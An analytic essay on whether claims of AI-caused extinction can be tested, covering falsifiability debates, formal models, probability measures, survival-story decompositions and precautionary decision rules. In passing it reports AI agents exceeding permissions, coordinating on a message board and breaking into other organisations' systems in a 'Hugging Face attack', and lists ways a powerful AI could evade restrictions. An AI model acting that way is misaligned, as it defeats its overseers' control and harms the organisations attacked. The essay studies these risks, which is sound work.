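"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is falsifiable in principle. A single superintelligence would refute it by leaving people alive for long enough that they could be confident it would continue to. The claim that a superintelligence won't kill everyone is also falsifiable, although nobody would survive to record the result. Both claims are hard to test before the event, but that is no reason to think either is false. An engineer's prediction that a bridge will collapse under a hundred lorries is meaningful even if nobody wants to drive a hundred lorries onto it.

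But the engineer can usually point to calculations that have worked on other bridges. Barnett and colleagues make this narrower demand, saying that the book's theory about training is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about systems before superintelligence.

The critics also say the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. This doesn't fit well with their complaint that the theory is unfalsifiable. If the theory predicts visible plotting, it is falsifiable and the evidence counts against it. If it predicts nothing about current models, their good behaviour can't count against it.

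Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that they predict visible plotting. They call language models "noisy sources of evidence" about the models' own motives, because developers repeatedly trained them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. But we know from long experience that very few people who bring in cookies are poisoners, and we have no such experience of superintelligent AIs. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares's point about noise applies mainly to what models say about themselves, so it is a weaker reason to ignore what models do when people give them tools and leave them to work.

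In an online debate about MIRI's views, one participant argued that falsifiability belongs to a comparison of two theories rather than to one theory alone. For theories X and Y and an observation O,

P(X | O) / P(Y | O) = [P(O | X) / P(O | Y)] × [P(X) / P(Y)]

If theories X and Y make observation O equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and O doesn't change their relative odds. On this account, a critic can't justify believing the alternative by saying that the doom theory is unfalsifiable. If the two theories predict the same things until it is too late, the alternative is just as unfalsifiable, and the critic should admit to preferring it on other grounds.

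Another participant replied with a case much like that of the unicorns. Nothing observed over a limited period can refute "Jesus will come again", but his arrival would refute "Jesus will not come again", so only the second claim is falsifiable in the sense philosophers normally use. The first participant answered that every day without his return is slight evidence against it. If the first claim gave a one in 10,000 chance of his return each day, then after 10,000 days without it, or about 27 years, the odds of the first claim relative to the second would have fallen to 37% of what they were.

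Both are right about the logic because they use the word differently. The comparison is more useful for AI because it makes people say which alternative they have in mind and what it predicts. It also shows that a year without an AI takeover is evidence against the pessimists only if their theory implied a real chance of a takeover, or some warning of one, that year.

Yudkowsky has defended the lack of near-term predictions by saying that end points can be easier to predict than the path to them. This is sometimes true. We can predict that a good chess program will beat almost any human, even though we can't predict its moves, and chemists often know the final state of a reaction better than the steps in between. But people know these outcomes from theory and long experience. Someone who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth should also be able to say roughly where it will be next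 month. Pessimists should be able to make some prediction about the systems that come before superintelligence. If they can't, they could still be right, but they have little basis for being very confident.

The optimists' view is also hard to refute. Barnett and colleagues say that developers can make AI safe by releasing it, finding problems and fixing them. OpenAI fixed GPT-4o and has added safeguards since the Hugging Face attack, so both failures can count as successes for this method. If every failure that developers later fix supports the view, only a failure they can't fix would count against it, and that failure might be the catastrophe.

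Optimists could avoid this by making a definite prediction, for example that the rate at which models exceed their permissions on a fixed set of difficult tasks will fall with every generation. The Hugging Face attack would have been early evidence against that prediction.

### Two older predictions

The first older prediction concerns human values. In a story that Yudkowsky published in 2007, a man asks a machine to get his mother out of a burning building, and the machine gets her out by blowing the building up. The man could have added that she should be alive, and then that she should be uninjured, but he would always have forgotten to mention something else he cared about.

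In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made part of this problem much easier. GPT-4 can explain why the son wouldn't want a plan that rescues his mother with an explosion. Barnett said MIRI had thought it would be very hard to build something developers could use to tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person does, and that GPT-4 came close to this. He didn't say that MIRI had expected AIs never to understand people.

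Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood, because MIRI had always worried about getting human values into an AI's preferences, which is different from getting them into its picture of the world. This position seems to predate GPT-4. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that fully understands what its programmers meant but doesn't care.

Critics also doubted that GPT-4's judgement would be good enough. A model may judge ordinary plans well, but a far more capable system would search a vast number of strange plans for the ones the model rates highest, and some of those may be terrible.

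GPT-4 is strong evidence that a machine can recognise a bad outcome without people spelling out everything they care about, but much weaker evidence about whether a powerful AI would avoid one. Barnett's critics are right to separate recognising bad outcomes from avoiding them. But if pessimists were worried partly because recognition seemed hard, they should be somewhat less worried now that it looks easier.

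The second prediction concerns how AGI would arrive. Yudkowsky took seriously the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small group might write a modest program that improved itself very quickly. He was sceptical of neural networks and put less weight on computing power than the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected progress to follow improvements in hardware. Moravec's view was closer to what happened. Large companies train huge neural networks at enormous cost, and people can follow their progress from one model to the next.

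Critics conclude that Yudkowsky has a poor record in forecasting AI and shouldn't be so confident about the outcome. Defenders answer that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capabilities, because even an AI with the abilities of a human genius might be able to kill everyone without first improving itself. They also say MIRI took AGI seriously when most people thought it wasn't coming.

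The defenders are probably right that slower progress doesn't refute the final outcome. But the scenario with a small team in a basement now looks very unlikely, and it was one of the clearest routes to an AI that nobody had a chance to test beforehand. Without it, the argument about the first try depends more on models hiding their aims.

### Could a formal model settle it?

If experiments can't settle the question safely, perhaps mathematics could. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a formal model would have to contain to be informative about the following claim, which they call the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law":

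> Virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction.

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether their version of the law is true. They call it weak because it applies only to extreme optimisation, which may never be achievable.

They illustrate their method with an example in which Bob tells Alice that her rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test Bob's argument, however accurate it is in other ways. They likewise take each step in a typical argument for extinction and ask what a model must include to represent it.

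| Step in the argument | What the model must include | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can't fully specify what they value | Concepts such as "harm" that are not basic building blocks of the model | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| An imperfect goal gives an AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings | Surroundings that the AI can take apart for resources | A virtual conference venue full of objects that nobody can change |
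| Extreme disruption kills everyone | An outcome that represents human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| A powerful AI gets around any restrictions | Some means of doing so, such as persuading others, copying itself, disabling the restrictions, or using effects its designer didn't foresee | A hypothetical model of Earth inside Minecraft |

The people who build the model must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. To prove anything rigorously, experts must be able to find strategies for the AI and show that they are close to the best possible. They can do this for some versions of poker, but not for the real world.

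Each requirement makes the model more complicated, so a model that meets all of them may be too complicated to solve. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which could cause the disaster researchers want to understand. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suspect that researchers may be unable to determine with current scientific methods whether AI-caused extinction is a real risk.

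They suspect this but have not proved it, and they offer some hope that researchers can split the question into smaller ones and study each with a manageable model. The last row of the table is the easiest to study this way. AISI's simulated networks can show whether a model gets past a barrier, but they contain no people and can't represent extinction, so they provide no evidence about the third step.

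The first row is harder to assess. GPT-4's grasp of human values suggests that people may not need to write a complete definition of what they care about. But Kovarik and colleagues point out that continually training an AI on human feedback can amount to giving it the goal of human approval. It is then unclear what happens when a very powerful system pursues that goal to the extreme.

A simple simulation in which everyone survives is very weak evidence that extinction won't happen, just as sea-level models that left out melting ice sheets couldn't show the worst case. A simple simulation in which everyone dies is similarly weak evidence that extinction will happen.

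### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that existing evidence is enough to assign a low probability to a near-term catastrophe caused by superintelligence. The classic argument for such a catastrophe begins with I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. El Louadi says that by November 2025 nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, or misalignment that was both lethal and impossible to fix.

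El Louadi calls for a Bayesian update after sixty years without any of these. But for nearly all of that time, computers were far too weak to start the process Good described, so they would almost certainly have failed to start it whether or not he was right. *AI 2027*, one of the two works El Louadi sets out to rebut, places its explosion after November 2025, so the lack of one by then is not evidence against that scenario.

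The two graphs in the paper are weaker evidence than they look. One shows AI improving along a straight line with no sudden acceleration. El Louadi calculated this line from the growth in computing power and an assumed formula for how computing power improves a model, not from test results, so the graph could not have shown a sudden acceleration that broke the formula.

The other shows that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. No model can score above 100%, so gains must shrink as scores approach it. A rise from 50% to 66.1% removes about a third of a model's errors, and so does a rise from 90% to 93.6%.

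Some of El Louadi's claims also no longer hold, given evidence from 2026. El Louadi said of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models that humans designed all their scaffolding, but GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools for the ARC-AGI-3 games. El Louadi describes current models as lacking the properties that would make the catastrophic scenarios plausible. The Hugging Face attack showed that models can now plan long-term, coordinate and break into other organisations' systems, although it was nowhere near a catastrophe. El Louadi also says that catastrophic failure rates have fallen by orders of magnitude every year, but cites no measurements.

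The claim about self-improvement has held up better. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The increase makes the idea that AI could help to build its successors much harder to dismiss as speculation, but nobody has yet observed the runaway process that Good described.

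El Louadi admits that data up to 2025 can't rule out a later acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to have refuted the argument's core mechanism. Much of the paper is about a different concern, that talk of extinction distracts people from job losses, surveillance and the power of a few large companies. That may be true, and it is a reason to pay more attention to those harms, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would be safe.

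## What should be done with scenarios that are neither verified nor refuted?

Someone who accepts that the evidence can't rule out a catastrophe still has to estimate how much risk remains and decide what to do in the meantime. People often reduce this risk to one number, p(doom), their probability that AI will destroy humanity or do comparable damage.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that P(doom) mixes randomness with ignorance. The roll of a die is random, but you may also be ignorant of what is on its sides. Lohn thinks ignorance is by far the larger problem in judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

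### A die with three unseen sides

If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, how sure should you be that the next roll will show a star?

Lohn gives three answers. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is what remains after you subtract the evidence against it. If C is the weight of evidence for the claim, N the weight against it and I the weight of ignorance, and the three add up to 1, then

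belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. Belief in a star is 1/6, because you know of only one side with a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides might also have stars. Lohn also calculates a probability from the known sides alone, C/(C + N), which gives 1/3.

Now suppose you see a fourth side.

| | Before | Fourth side is blank | Fourth side has a star |
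|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a star | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| Plausibility of a star | 4/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 |
| Probability of a star | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Could four or more sides have stars? | Yes | No | Yes |

Finding a blank side turns some of your ignorance into evidence against a star, so plausibility falls and belief stays the same. Finding a star raises belief without changing plausibility. Both change the probability, so someone told only that it fell from 1/3 to 1/4 can't tell whether you found new evidence against a star or lost some of the evidence for one.

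The bottom row works like a list of verified and refuted possibilities. One blank side refutes the claim that at least four sides have stars, but the list doesn't show any progress towards refuting a weaker claim, such as that at least two sides do.

The same measures can describe the claim that someone will use AI to black out a continent within ten years. Suppose an analyst gives a weight of 0.05 to the evidence for the claim, 0.35 to the evidence against it, and 0.60 to ignorance. These numbers and the changes in the table are invented.

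| | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 5% | 65% | 12.5% |
| After a clean test, which moves 0.05 from ignorance to evidence against | 5% | 60% | 11.1% |
| After an alarming test, which moves 0.10 from evidence against to ignorance | 5% | 75% | 16.7% |

The bottom row is a reasonable way to treat the results from AISI's Zero Energy network. One reason to doubt the blackout scenario was that no model could take over a well-defended network by itself. GPT-6 Astra's result removed that reason, but it didn't show that anyone would cause a blackout. A single probability of a blackout would rise after this result, just as it would if the police found a group planning an attack.

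Lohn uses the measures to reinterpret a real disagreement. In one study, a group of people concerned about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.25, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. The two groups could still give the same weight to the case for catastrophe and disagree about the case against it. The formula gives their two probabilities if the weights for, against and unknown are 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998 for the concerned group, and 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5 for the sceptics. But nobody asked the groups the extra questions that would show whether this is what they meant.

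The method is harder to justify for AI than for dice, because a die has sides to count. A weight of 0.35 for the evidence against a blackout is still a guess, and Lohn admits that belief and plausibility are attempts to quantify the unknowable. When several people's guesses are combined, the result also depends on how the analyst treats ignorance and disagreement. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, with a plausibility of 1. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, their combined belief is only about 0.03 or 0.04. The plausibility is then 0.32 if the analyst counts their disagreement as ignorance and 0.04 if not.

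A scenario can also get a high plausibility because the person rating it knows little about the subject. Someone who knows nothing about power grids should give every story about them a plausibility of 1. The number is useful only alongside an account of what the person has looked into, and a plausibility of 65% is not a forecast.

### Should governments use the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk at all. They don't object to the estimates as an academic exercise, or to companies using them. But a government has to be able to justify restricting people's freedom, and they think nobody can justify these numbers.

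Someone might try to estimate the probability of such a scenario from similar cases, from a theory, or from personal judgement. An insurer can estimate your chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but there is no set of similar cases for human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, although nobody has seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small impacts to large ones. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop and how people will govern it. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with very good records of predicting events such as elections and wars, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

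| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, and few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record on other questions can't show which forecasters to trust on extinction risk. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another does too, but never gives a figure below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Their forecasts differ only on very rare events, and by less than one percentage point. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still overstate extinction risk by a factor of ten thousand.

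This is a strong argument against treating 3% as a measurement. It is less effective against every use of the numbers, because some decisions don't need a precise figure. If a safety measure would remove a risk completely, it is worth its cost whenever

probability of the harm > cost of the measure / size of the harm

A measure that costs a thousandth of the harm is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%. The median estimates of the AI experts and the superforecasters both exceed that, so the groups can disagree by a factor of eight and still reach the same decision. A measure that costs a fiftieth of the harm is worth taking only above 2%. The AI experts' median would justify it, but even the superforecasters' 75th percentile would not.

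Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that all these estimates may be far too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They are also wary of calculations like this one when the harm is extinction. If someone treats extinction as almost infinitely bad, even a tiny probability of it justifies almost any measure, much as Pascal argued that any chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God.

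But refusing to use a probability doesn't make a policy neutral, because a government that leaves AI development alone also exposes people to whatever risk there is. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions because restrictions limit freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of the estimates. One reader of their essay pointed out that if the risk can't be estimated, they can't confidently claim, as they do, that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

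Another reader pointed out that even an accurate p(doom) doesn't measure how much a policy would change the risk, which is what a policymaker needs to know. The chance that an asteroid will kill us might be close to zero because we would deflect it, which is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Similarly, a forecaster's p(doom) may be low because it assumes safety work that someone wants to cut.

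I would keep the estimates but never use one alone. Lohn's two extra questions, how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, take almost no effort to ask and make it harder to present a guess as a finding.

### Routes that nobody has listed

Forecasters who break a probability into parts also need a complete list of the parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, list ways for humanity to survive rather than ways for it to die:

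- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable extremely powerful systems that do have the goal of destroying humanity.

If this list is complete, AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. The probability of that is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of these chances is 50%, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

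Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how sensitive the estimated risk of doom is to connections between the stories. Some oversight methods would use AI to monitor AI, and they work only if the monitoring AI is aligned. Suppose these methods account for half of the 50% chance that oversight succeeds. Oversight then has only a 25% chance of success if alignment fails. This raises the overall risk of doom to 0.5³ × 0.75, or about 9.4%.

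The philosopher Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objects that the list may leave out ways to survive. Many extremely powerful systems might exist, most with goals that conflict with ours, but none could take over because the others would stop it. People would then survive without overseeing any of the systems, for roughly the same reason that no single human has killed everyone else. If Cappelen and colleagues overlooked such scenarios, their method makes doom look more likely than it is.

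Adding a fifth story called "anything else" would make the list logically complete, but Dung points out that this doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the chance of something they have no concrete idea of. Grossi calculates that giving "anything else" a 50% chance of failing halves the risk, from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If it turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.39%. Dividing the original 50% among the four would instead keep the risk at 3.1%, and no evidence favours either calculation.

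Grossi adds that a calculation like 0.5⁴ treats the future of AI as risk in Knight's sense, with known odds, and leaves out two kinds of uncertainty. People may not know all the possible outcomes, and they may not know what their own actions will lead to. For example, governments might try to ban further research after an AI accident. If the ban failed and somebody built a very powerful system anyway, oversight methods might be years out of date, so the attempted ban would have made things worse.

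Dung suggests setting both an upper and a lower limit on the probability of doom. A list of ways to survive gives the upper limit, because adding a missing one could only lower the estimate. A list of ways AI could destroy humanity gives the lower limit, because adding a missing one could only raise it. The true probability should lie between them, and if the lower limit is above the upper one, somebody has made a mistake. The limits resemble belief and plausibility, and the gap between them represents what nobody has thought of. But both limits depend on the accuracy of the estimates behind them.

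In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their estimate is an upper limit, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party. You list the usual reasons for not coming, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if your friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on the list.

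The comparison favours Dung. You can make a good list of reasons someone might miss a party because you have seen many people miss parties, but nobody has seen a species build something far more intelligent than itself and survive. People also have a poor record of predicting what new technology will do. For example, Grossi mentions that Bell Laboratories at first declined to apply for a patent on the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones.

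The upper limit also covers less than it seems to. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that a race to develop AI could lead to nuclear war between the United States and China before anyone builds an extremely powerful system. A great many people would then die even though the technical plateau had held. The calculation also excludes the three blackout scenarios, because millions of people die in them but humanity survives.

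### Inventing disasters and pricing them

A scenario has to be stated before it can be tested, so it may help to make stating them someone's job. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes that teams of writers produce detailed accounts of AI catastrophes, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Decision-makers would receive a summary, and the process would repeat regularly.

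The model for this is an exercise that American insurers already do for terrorism. A government programme gave them a scenario in which a car bomb explodes on a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, spreading 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium over an area that depends on the wind. Although nothing like it had ever happened, insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

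In its simplest form, the calculation adds up the losses from however many disasters occur in a period:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If a certain kind of blackout happened once in 500 years on average and cost $2 trillion, the expected loss would be $4 billion a year. A second route to disaster that was as likely and as costly would double that, so an analyst who had not thought of it would estimate only half the expected loss.

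Carpenter and colleagues sort disasters into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round moves some from the unimagined group to the imagined one. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, this gives better estimates than past disasters alone. They also expect it to calm some fears, because a vague story can seem less likely once somebody has to fill in every step. They want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, presumably so that the writers don't avoid stories that are hard to price.

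Underwriters would probably estimate the cost of a scenario much better than its likelihood. They know a good deal about what happens to hospitals, factories and food supplies when the power goes off, whatever the cause. Their estimates of likelihood would have all the problems Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Vivid detail can also mislead. Adding a street corner and a time of day to "a bomb goes off in Atlanta" may make the story feel more likely, although the added detail can only make it less likely.

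The teams also cannot tell how many disasters they have failed to imagine. If several teams working separately kept producing the same scenarios, that might mean the list was nearly complete, or that the teams thought alike. The scenarios would still be useful to evaluators, who could look for a necessary condition of each one to test.

### Choosing without probabilities

A decision can't always wait for better numbers. Suppose a developer has a new model and can't tell whether it could help someone black out a power grid. The following are invented values for the developer's options, where 0 means no change from the present.

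| Option | The model can't do it | It can, but safeguards would hold | It can, and safeguards would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Release with safeguards | 8 | 8 | −100 |
| Hold the model back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case rule, or maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that means holding the model back. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* uses the phrase "Live to fight another day" to sum up the thinking behind such rules.

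Few people would follow the rule everywhere, since it would stop them crossing the road. For the conditions under which it makes sense, *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* refers to the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose 2006 paper *A Core Precautionary Principle* gives four:

- The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees.
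- The other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The developer might well meet the condition about probabilities, and a continental blackout is unacceptable. Whether the developer meets the condition about gains depends on what the model is for. It gives up little by waiting if the model would mainly write slightly better advertisements, but people outside the company could lose a lot from the delay if the model might speed up the search for new antibiotics.

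Another rule, the Hurwicz criterion, takes the best case into account as well. It gives each option the value

β × best case + (1 − β) × worst case

where β, between 0 and 1, measures how much weight the best case gets. In the table, this rule ranks releasing the model without safeguards above releasing it with them for every β above 0. Both options have the same worst case, the unprotected model has a slightly better best case, and the rule ignores the middle column, where the safeguards prevent a disaster. That seems a good reason not to use it for decisions about safeguards.

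In robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, analysts test each option against many possible futures, find out where it fails, and look for changes that would make it fail less. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* describes this as a systematic way of asking whether you could still defend your choice looking back from each of those futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) discusses robust satisficing, a decision rule associated with the method, which is roughly to choose the option that does well enough across the widest range of futures.

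The answer depends on what counts as "well enough". If the developer wants a value of at least 5, releasing with safeguards succeeds in two of the three futures and holding back succeeds in none. If it wants to avoid any loss, holding back succeeds in all three. Counting futures is also arbitrary, because splitting "safeguards would fail" into theft of the weights and a clever prompt would turn two out of three into two out of four. The method is more useful for improving the options than for choosing between them. For example, releasing with safeguards fails only in the right-hand column, so the developer's next task is to work out how the safeguards might fail.

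### Can mere possibility forbid everything?

Holding the model back could also have terrible consequences, which the table leaves out. A pandemic might break out that the model would have helped to stop, or a less careful rival might take the lead. If the developer enters −100 for either of these, every option has the same worst case and maximin gives no guidance. A stricter rule that forbids any action that could lead to catastrophe would forbid all three options.

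*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible application, argues that eliminating the worst case can be a serious mistake if doing so imposes high risks and costs, gives up large benefits or "miracles", or creates uncertain risks of its own. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* shows mathematically that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Most people accept such trade-offs, so they would have to reject either those versions or one of the assumptions behind the proofs.

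The usual reply is Gardiner's condition that the outcomes must be realistic. According to Hopster, a philosopher at the University of Twente, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to accept this condition, and nobody thinks we should take precautions against every imaginable catastrophe. This condition stops the rule from forbidding everything, but somebody has to decide which scenarios are realistic. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* notes Sven Ove Hansson's point that this decision can influence the outcome as much as the choice of rule does.

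Modal falsificationism counts every stated scenario as possible until someone refutes it, so it admits too many scenarios for deciding on precautions. Modal inductivism admits too few, and would have led us to ignore the ice sheets. A workable compromise is to take precautions against an open scenario when there is evidence that its main steps can happen, even if nobody has seen them happen together. By that test, the attack on Hugging Face made the many-agents blackout much more realistic. The same test applies to the dangers of holding back. The claim that a rival might take the lead easily passes, but the claim that this particular model would have stopped a pandemic needs more support than the fact that someone thought of it.

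Kate Vredenburgh, another of Cappelen and colleagues' critics, worries that the precautionary principle may forbid too little. If the danger builds up gradually, no single year of AI development adds enough risk to justify a ban, so the principle never applies. Cappelen and colleagues answer that each year also makes the next one harder to stop, because people come to depend on AI, and that this should count as part of the year's risk. They add that the total must eventually cross the principle's limit, but concede that it would be difficult in practice to tell when it had.

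### Acting before the evidence is in

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may arrive too late to prevent the harm.

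Advocates of evidence-based AI policy tend to fear acting too early, while their critics fear that a demand for evidence will become an excuse for delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that tobacco companies used such demands to hold off regulation for decades, and that AI companies control much of the evidence about their own systems. It therefore argues that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document risks and report incidents.

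This proposal is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, even though they oppose restrictions on AI development. They want governments to respond faster to new evidence. They also want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A duty to report incidents is one such policy. It might have alerted people outside OpenAI to the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, although they might not have understood its importance any better than OpenAI's leaders did.

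Rules that produce evidence don't help with a danger that gives no warning, and they can't settle what to do once a warning arrives. To settle that in advance, Holden Karnofsky has proposed "if-then" commitments, in which a developer says beforehand what it will do if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Such a commitment avoids part of the dilemma, because the developer takes on the burden of acting only if the evidence appears. People also have to argue about what the evidence would mean before they know whose view it will undercut. But the trigger has to come well before the harm. If the feared harm is an AI blacking out a continent, for example, a promise to pause when a model first crosses between two simulated networks might leave time to act.
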